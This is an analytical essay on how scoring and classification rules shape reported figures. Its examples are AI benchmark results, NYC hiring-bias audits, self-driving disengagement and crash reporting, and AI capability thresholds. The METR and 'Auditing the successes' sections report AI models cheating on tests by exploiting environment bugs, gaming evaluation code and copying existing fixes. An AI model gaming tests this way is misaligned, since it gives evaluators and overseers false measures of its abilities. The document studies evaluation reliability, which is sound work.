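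METR runs the agent six times on each task, grades each run as a success or a failure, and fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length. Such a curve can take the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the expert's time, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half.

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR normally marks a cheating run as a failure, but it also published results under two other rules.

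| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – |

The choice also affects the model's rank. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earlier scored at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol scores below that under METR's standard rule and far above it if cheating counts as success.

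### How a few long tasks move the horizon

An invented example with tasks of only two lengths shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on one-hour tasks. Of its 20 runs on 16-hour tasks, 8 are honest successes, 7 involve cheating and 5 are failures.

| Treatment of the 7 cheating runs | Success rate at 16 hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40% (8/20) | 10 hours |
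| Discarded | 62% (8/13) | 34 hours |
| Success | 75% (15/20) | 256 hours |

In the last row, the odds of success fall from 9 to 1 at one hour to 3 to 1 at 16 hours, so making the task 16 times as long divides the odds by 3. At that rate, the odds would be even at 256 hours. The agent never attempted a task anywhere near that long, so the horizon is extrapolated from how slowly its success rate falls on shorter ones.

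According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the real suite are 16 hours or longer, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. That is reason enough not to rely on the figures of 71 and 270 hours.

Discarding the cheating runs removes the evidence that matters most for estimating the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%. A strong agent nearly always succeeds on tasks of a few minutes, so the estimate depends mostly on long tasks. METR found that discarding the cheating runs left several of those tasks with no data.

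Extra runs on the remaining tasks would not make up for the loss, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With so few long tasks left, the upper end of the interval rises to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

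Discarding cheating runs also assumes that the agent, working honestly, would have done as well on them as on the others. If it cheats mainly where it cannot find an honest solution, its success rate on the remaining runs is too high. Counting cheating as failure may make the rate too low, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Even 11.3 hours is not a firm lower limit, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

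METR therefore concluded that none of the three figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It added that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced different figures. METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

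METR's re-scoring does well on the tests for a legitimate correction, which are that the rule is set beforehand, applied to every system and disclosed. METR counted cheating as failure under its existing method, and readers can see what scores the alternatives would have produced. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

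Counting cheating as failure is usually strict because it denies the developer credit, but it is lenient in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities because it lowers the estimate of what the model can do. Publishing the higher figures as well lets readers interpret the results for either purpose.

### The same choice for earlier models

METR had faced a milder version of the problem in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs (about 4%). It also found seven faulty tasks, some of which were ambiguous or required something the agent had no means of doing.

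| Treatment | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks kept | About 2 h 42 min |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks kept | About 3 h 48 min |
| Cheating counts as success, seven faulty tasks removed | About 5 h 15 min |

Reclassifying 4% of the runs changed the horizon by more than an hour, but every figure in the table was still low enough for METR to reach the same conclusion about risk. METR could therefore report one main figure and include the others as checks.

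METR found the seven tasks by examining failed runs, which it calls "a highly biased procedure", and kept them in its main estimate. Removing them would have raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and the newer model by about 28%, so the comparison between the two did not depend on them.

GPT-5.4, released between these two models, may have had a similar gap. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives horizons of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the exploits counted. Both figures are unconfirmed, because the source is an AI-generated news item and METR's update log shows only that it added GPT-5.4 in April 2026.

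### Twenty-three missing tasks

Unlike a cheating run, a task that a developer leaves out of a test produces no output to re-score, but it is still possible to calculate how much the task could have changed the score.

SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task version of the software-repair test SWE-bench. In its launch post for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported scores on a fixed subset of 477 tasks and said the other 23 would not run on its internal infrastructure.

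Let $s$ be the published score on the 477 tasks and $e$ the unknown success rate on the other 23. The score on all 500 would be

$$\frac{477s + 23e}{500} = 0.954s + 0.046e$$

Since $e$ is between 0 and 1, the full score lies between $0.954s$ and $0.954s$ plus 4.6 percentage points. The exclusion raises the model's score only if the model would have done worse on the excluded tasks than on the rest.

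OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives the lower limit for another model, GPT-4.1, which was tested with the same 23 tasks omitted. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on the remaining 477 tasks. Its score would be 52.1% if it failed all 23 omitted tasks and 56.7% if it passed them all.

Other evaluators left out different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, lists several examples on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The table shows what a published score of 70% could mean in each case.

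| Tasks used | Used by | Possible score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 477 | OpenAI, for o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 66.8% to 71.4% |
| 484 | Epoch AI | 67.8% to 71.0% |
| 489 | Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.5% to 70.7% |
| 500 | Anthropic, for later models | 70.0% |

A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks is not necessarily better than one that scores 68% on all 500. Two models tested on the same 477 are easier to compare, but if their scores are close, their order on the full set could still differ.

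The real effect is probably much smaller than these limits. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its own 16 problem tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models had solved 11 of those 16 at least once in public runs, so the tasks are not especially hard when they do run. OpenAI's list is longer and could contain harder tasks, but nothing published suggests a difference of several points.

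According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls its steps, moved GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points. That is more than twice the largest effect the 23 tasks could have.

OpenAI's exclusion also looks legitimate. It said it left out tasks whose reference solutions didn't run on its systems, which it could check without looking at any model's answers. It used the same subset for all its SWE-bench runs in the o3 launch, and the GPT-4.1 post lists every omitted task. The main objection is that OpenAI could have avoided the exclusion, since Anthropic later got all 500 tasks to run.

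### Tests that reject correct answers

Some tasks run without errors but grade answers wrongly. Each SWE-bench task is based on a problem report in a public software project and the code change that resolved it. The model receives the report and the existing code, and a program then grades its output using tests not given to the model, with no partial credit.

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 original tasks and kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

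The auditors took the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They judged that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation ("narrow") | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions the description omits ("wide") | 26 | 18.8% |
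| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious flaw found | 56 | 40.6% |

In one narrow task, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a model that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails. In one wide task, the original programmers fixed three problems at once and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 audited, not among all 500 in the benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but the true share could be higher because the other 362 tasks were not audited.

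Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent record of results, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026. If that result covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. If the 82 tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

Claude Opus 5 may have seen some of the tasks in training, as the models in OpenAI's audit apparently had. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the reference fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. A newer model might also be better at guessing what a project's programmers would have done. The audit contains no evidence on how Claude Opus 5 passed.

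The same flaw can therefore produce both false failures and false passes. A test that requires a name the task doesn't state wrongly fails a model that solves the problem independently, and it may pass a model that remembers the name without understanding the problem. As models learn more of the public solutions, they start to pass some flawed tasks they used to fail, so an audit of failures will miss those tasks.

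### Auditing only the failures

Suppose a system solves 70 of 100 tasks, but the grader wrongly fails 10 of these and wrongly passes 10 of the other 30. The reported score is still 70% because the errors cancel out. The table shows the score after auditors correct every error in the results they examine.

| Outputs audited | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 70% |
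| Failures only | 70 | 10 | 80% |
| Passes only | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Both | 70 | 0 | 70% |

Every correction in the second row is right, but the score is now 10 points too high. More generally, let $\pi$ be the true share of tasks solved, $\alpha$ the share of solved tasks that the grader fails, and $\beta$ the share of unsolved tasks that it passes. The reported score is

$$\pi(1-\alpha) + (1-\pi)\beta$$

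Auditing only the failures can remove wrongful failures ($\alpha$) but not mistaken passes ($\beta$), so the corrected score is $\pi + (1-\pi)\beta$. This is never below the true score $\pi$, and the excess is largest for weak systems because they have the most unsolved tasks that could be passed by mistake.

Removing the faulty tasks instead of regrading them has a similar effect. A system that passes 400 of 500 tasks, including 30 of the 82 flawed ones, scores 80%. Without the 82 tasks, it scores 370 out of 418, or 88.5%, and any task it passed because of a weak test still counts.

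OpenAI wanted to know why models failed, so it was right to audit tasks that o3 struggled with. When the best systems pass four-fifths of a test, the failures are fewer and more likely to contain faulty tasks. But a set chosen this way will contain few tests that are too easy to pass, and neither of the audit's main categories covers them.

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. It did not use the audit to re-score any models. The audited tasks were selected using one model's results, which would have been a serious problem in a corrected leaderboard. It matters less as a reason for dropping the test, because dropping it raises nobody's score.

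### A broader audit of SWE-bench Pro

The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark, made less than five months earlier.

This time an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests, the models' attempts and the records of their failures, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate team of software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

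The engineers formed their own view from the task, its tests and the reference solution before reading the automated analysis, which reduces the risk that they simply agreed with it. They also reported several faults in a single task more often than the first review did.

Unlike the earlier audit, this one has a category for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks). This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, which suggests that weak tests are hard to recognise even for reviewers looking for them. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no deeper review, so both shares may be too low.

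Models must also have passed many of the broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks. If 249 are broken, the minimum is 105. Tests that are too lenient cannot explain all of these passes, because the reviews put only 30 and 69 tasks, respectively, in that category. Models must therefore have passed some of the other broken tasks, either by inferring the missing requirements or by getting them from somewhere else.

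Deleting the broken tasks would not produce a trustworthy score, because the 445 unflagged tasks would remain unchecked. OpenAI did not publish a ranking corrected this way. It advised developers to examine their results carefully and called for experienced programmers to write new, purpose-built tests.

### A corrected mathematics test

Epoch AI kept FrontierMath, its set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, but corrected it and scored models again. The problems fall into Tiers 1 to 3 and a harder Tier 4, and each has one answer that a program can check.

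In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised new scores once people had checked the whole set. The corrected version appeared on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
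| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The corrections and removals together affected 147 problems, or 42% of the original set. Epoch AI says the review covered all four tiers, not just the problems that models failed. That makes it better suited to finding errors that raised scores as well as those that lowered them. For example, if a model had matched a wrong answer in the old key, the correction turns its pass into a failure.

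Such losses are probably rare, since a model is unlikely to match a wrong key when the answer is an unusual number or formula. Wrong keys will much more often have marked correct answers as wrong. Consistent with this, backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar. This general rise is therefore not evidence that the audit was biased.

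Removal matters more in Tier 4, where it affected 7 of only 50 problems. If a model had solved 20 of the 50 and failed all seven that were removed, its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% without any change to its answers. Someone comparing an old score with a new one could therefore mistake the correction for progress. Epoch AI has kept the first version available so that readers can tell which version a score refers to.

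Epoch AI announced the review before it had the new scores and applied the corrected set to a range of models, which is most of what a fair correction requires. Outsiders must largely trust the individual changes because only 12 problems are public. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses. Publishing how many verdicts changed in each direction for each model would be a useful check without revealing any problems.

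### Auditing the successes

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's records instead of solving the task.

In a blog post, the software vendor Hyrax (2026) relays findings from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. In 63% of its successful runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor closed off the project history, restricted internet access and ran the test again, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

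These figures let readers compare METR's three treatments with a result from new runs. The middle rows of the table assume one run per task.

| Treatment of runs that retrieved a fix | Score |
|---|---|
| Success | 87.1% |
| Discarded | 71.4% |
| Failure | 32.2% |
| New runs with retrieval restricted | 73.0% |

Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have understated the model's ability by about 41 points, because it could solve most of those tasks when it had to. Discarding the runs gives a score close to the new result here, but only if the model retrieved fixes for easy and hard tasks alike. In METR's evaluation, discarding such runs left no data for long tasks.

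The new runs are better evidence of what the model can do without copying. But restricting internet access also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately consult, so 73.0% may be slightly too low. The figure could also be too high if the model still remembered some fixes from its training.

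## Official reports: hiring audits, driverless-car tests and AI capability levels

A benchmark score mainly affects a developer's reputation and sales. In some official reports, the category an output falls into also determines whether a company must publish a statistic, report a crash or add safeguards to an AI model. The company often helps assign the category and may have fewer duties if the output falls on one side of a cut-off. Companies can therefore focus their effort on cases near the cut-off, as happens with pass marks, but the incentive alone is not evidence that any company has done so.

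### The impact ratio in New York hiring

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that screens people for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, it is

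$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate for a group}}{\text{selection rate for the most selected group}}$$

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The table shows part of the rules' worked example for a tool that screens CVs.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
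| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The first two rows compare the sexes, and the other three compare combined groups, among which white men have the highest selection rate.

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it, but the figure could help someone sue the employer under other laws. Employers therefore have a reason to keep their published ratios above 0.8, or to publish nothing.

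### Small groups and unknown applicants

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example of 2,571 applicants, the cutoff is about 51 people, so the auditor could exclude three of the 14 combined groups. One of the three, a group of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, has the only ratio below 0.8 in the example, at 0.79.

Excluding so small a group makes statistical sense, because selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But the 2% rule applies to a group's share of the data, whatever its size. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough to give a fairly precise selection rate.

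The auditor must explain any exclusion and still publish the excluded group's number of applicants and selection rate. A reader can work out the missing ratio by dividing 41.2% by 52.2%. If auditors follow the rule, excluding a group makes a low ratio less visible but does not hide it.

DCWP added the exclusion to the final version of its rules after public comments. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that the exclusion has no basis in the text of the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, found that employers had used the exclusion to omit 20% of impact ratios from the published record, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

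Applicants whose sex or race is unknown also drop out of the calculation, although the summary must state how many there are. The city's example has 250. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how to calculate what such a gap could conceal. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and there are $x$ unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

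$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and that the tool rejected every one of them. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84 relative to white applicants. Including the 250 applicants with missing demographic data could put that ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, assuming the selection rate for white applicants stays the same. For women, a much larger group, the range is only 0.81 to 1.17, so the missing data could not bring their ratio below 0.8.

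Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate limits on the impact ratios, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When the researchers spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

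An employer could in principle exploit this by collecting less demographic information, but neither study shows that any employer did. This information can also be missing because applicants decline to state their race.

### The choice of data and cut-off

Some tools score each applicant and leave the employer to set the cut-off. For these tools, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, and that median may be far from the employer's cut-off.

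Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are selected at a third of the men's rate. The audit would still report 1.00, and the employer would have followed the rules.

Auditors also differ over which group to use as the comparison. The city's definition divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The choice of group can move a ratio across the 0.8 line. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio is 0.70 compared with the first group and 0.84 compared with the second.

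An employer without enough records can use data from other employers that use the same tool, or artificial test data. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In some of these, the auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in others every group had exactly the same selection rate. In a large sample, random scores will produce ratios close to 1 however biased the real tool is, so such an audit provides almost no information about the tool's effect on applicants. This documented failure of measurement could as easily come from carelessness as from a wish for a good result.

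A broad average can also hide differences between jobs, even if nobody designs the categories to hide them. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed applicants through a public employment agency in Barcelona. Women made up 51.5% of those who registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 times men's for full-time jobs. The researchers argue that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory.

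### Employers decide whether they are covered

Local Law 144 applies only to a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties. The law covers an employer that counts the score for 60% of a decision, but one that counts the score for 30% and an interview for 70% can argue that the law does not apply.

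The law firm Fisher Phillips states in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly say they are not covered by the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. An employer could move itself out of the covered category by giving its managers more say in hiring, which may be what some supporters of the law want, or by changing only its written description of how it hires, which changes nothing for applicants. An outsider can rarely tell which it has done.

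Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

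The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing report does not show that an employer broke the law. The employer may use no such software, may have decided that its software is not covered, or may have hidden the report where the students could not find it. Outsiders do not know how many employers should have published an audit, so they cannot calculate the share that failed to.

Among the reports that did appear, only nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both results could describe the same tools, because each audit reports many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to count. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and were spread randomly across reports, about half of all reports with 30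 ratios would contain at least one.

The best evidence of selection concerns which audits employers publish. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took its report down before their study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool in New York. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Some thought that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths line. These are accounts from people in the industry rather than a count, but they give reason to doubt that the favourable published results are representative.

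### Checking the published audits

The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company could account for several of them.

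DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and the state auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's general helpline. Three-quarters of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department, so a low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller's staff had flagged. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts hiring audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

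All 32 companies were on the list because they had published an audit, so even a perfect review would have missed every employer that had decided it was not covered. Deciding that is the easier way to avoid an unfavourable ratio.

### What California counted as a disengagement

Companies that test self-driving cars have had similar freedom to interpret what they report. Until recently, California required them to file an annual count of disengagements, or times when the car's autonomous mode was switched off. For cars with a test driver, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered detected failures of the technology and situations in which safe operation required the driver to take control immediately.

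The second case depends on a judgement about what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. A driver who takes over when a cyclist swerves never learns whether the car would have braked. Google said in its first disengagement report, published in December 2015, that it replayed such moments in a simulator to see whether the car would have behaved safely on its own. It reported 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles, 272 for detected failures and 69 for safety. It left out routine disengagements, which were far more numerous.

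An invented example shows the effect of the definition. Suppose a company's test cars drive 10,000 miles and the human drivers take control 200 times. In 5 cases the system detected a fault, in 15 a simulation suggests the car would have done something unsafe, and in 180 the driver was being cautious or had finished the test.

| What the company counts | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
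|---|---|---|
| Every takeover | 200 | 50 |
| Faults and takeovers needed for safety | 20 | 500 |
| Detected faults only | 5 | 2,000 |

The car is the same in every row. Google's approach fits the wording of the rule, and Google disclosed its method, so the approach is not gaming in itself. But a company that used a more lenient simulator would report fewer disengagements, and a reader comparing two companies' totals could not tell whether the lower one came from a better car or from more lenient counting.

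A company could also improve its overall disengagement rate by adding easy motorway miles. Companies had to state the type of road for each disengagement, but they only had to report distance as a monthly total for each vehicle. A reader could see that a car had ten disengagements on city streets, but not whether it had driven 100 or 10,000 miles on them.

A company could also stay out of the reports by describing its product differently. In letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in late 2020, Tesla classified the city-driving feature it was testing as driver assistance because a person had to supervise it throughout. Under that classification, the disengagement rule did not apply. The description matched how Tesla told drivers to use the feature, but it also meant the company did not have to count how often they had to step in.

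### What replaced the disengagement reports

In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), the California DMV complained of heavy overreporting of routine deactivations and said it wanted to focus on events relevant to safety. It adopted new rules in April 2026, some of which took effect immediately while others were to follow over the following months, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

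California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old definition as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the regulation itself mentions only failures and takeovers needed for safety. Since even the regulator read its own rule more broadly than the text, differences between companies are unsurprising and are weak evidence that any of them was trying to improve its figures.

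Under the new rules, a company testing with a driver reports a driver's takeover only if it was a response to a system failure. The DMV defines such a failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Depending on the permit, manufacturers must also report collisions and immobilised vehicles, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

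This should remove most of the 180 harmless takeovers in the example, but it could also remove some of the 15 that mattered. If every sensor and program is working normally but the car misjudges a gap in traffic, the company has to decide whether that counts as a malfunction. The old rule covered any takeover needed for safety, whether or not anything had broken. The new wording gives companies an incentive to call such a case a driver's precaution, but too little time has passed for evidence that they respond to it. Comparing the new totals with the old ones also can't show whether the cars have improved.

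### Which crashes count under the federal order

A crash is harder to reinterpret than a takeover, but regulators still have to decide which crashes involve an automated system. In Standing General Order 2021-01, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires a company to consider a crash for reporting if the system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before the crash began.

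The 30-second window closes a loophole, since a crash still counts if a driver-assistance system switches itself off one second before impact. When NHTSA investigated Tesla cars that had hit stationary emergency vehicles, it found that Autopilot had, on average, given up control less than a second before the first impact. This does not show that Tesla designed the system to avoid blame, because a system may well hand over control when it detects a situation it can't manage. Under the 30-second rule, the crash counts whatever the reason for the handover.

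The order also sets how severe a crash must be to be reportable, and the threshold is lower for vehicles that drive themselves than for those that assist a driver. For driver assistance, a crash is reportable if someone dies or goes to hospital, if the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deploys. Until 2025, a crash also qualified if a vehicle had to be towed away.

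NHTSA's third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, stopped requiring companies to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle was towed. For self-driving vehicles, it set a $1,000 property-damage threshold for reporting minor crashes. It also gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA said it wanted to cut unnecessary and duplicate reporting and focus on critical safety information.

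Suppose a company had 100 reportable driver-assistance crashes a year under the old rule, and 30 of them qualified only because a vehicle was towed. With the same crashes, it would report 70 under the new rule. The amendment alone would account for this 30% fall, so comparisons across June 2025 should exclude tow-only crashes from the earlier period. Unlike a company relabelling its own crashes, the regulator made this change publicly and for every company. The change still helps companies with many minor crashes the most.

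The order also depends on how many of its crashes each company knows about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it may look more dangerous. NHTSA warns readers about this and about the lack of data on miles driven. Without a common denominator, readers can use the reports to identify individual hazards but not to rank manufacturers by safety.

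### Who has to prove an AI model's level

Frontier AI developers sort whole models into categories by how dangerous their abilities are. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development.

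In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns serious help with known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones.

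No test can show with certainty whether a model has reached a given capability level, so a developer also needs a rule for doubtful cases. It can assign the higher level unless it has ruled that level out, or only after proof that the model has reached it. These rules give the developer incentives to do very different kinds of testing.

Suppose that before any testing, there is a 50% chance that a model has reached the higher level. A weak test would detect the dangerous ability in 40% of the models that have it, and a strong test in 90%. Neither gives false alarms. The table shows the probability the developer should assign to the higher level if either test finds nothing.

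| Testing | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance that the model is dangerous after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| Weak | 60% | 37.5% |
| Strong | 10% | 9.1% |

If the developer must bring the chance below 10% to rule out the higher level, only the strong test is enough. If it needs proof to assign the higher level, the model stays at the lower level in all three cases, and the developer doesn't need to test. A developer that prefers the lower level therefore has a reason to test well under the first rule and badly under the second.

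A developer could still game the first rule by overstating how good its test is or choosing a low initial estimate. If the prior chance is set at 10% instead of 50%, the weak test lowers it to 6.3%, and the model passes. An outside evaluator would need to know both the score and how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability.

Developers have publicly used the first rule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model did. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card.

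OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra a level higher. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it placed the model there. Two days later it began to release Astra but limited access to the full cyber abilities to a small group. A developer has less reason to avoid a category when it can still sell a restricted version of a model placed in that category.

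Anthropic reached the opposite result for Claude Mythos 5 at its upper threshold, CB-2. Its June 2026 system card acknowledges that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concludes that it has not crossed that threshold. Both statements can be true, because a model might speed up work on known weapons without helping anyone invent a new one. The result therefore depends as much on the definition of "novel" as on measurement.

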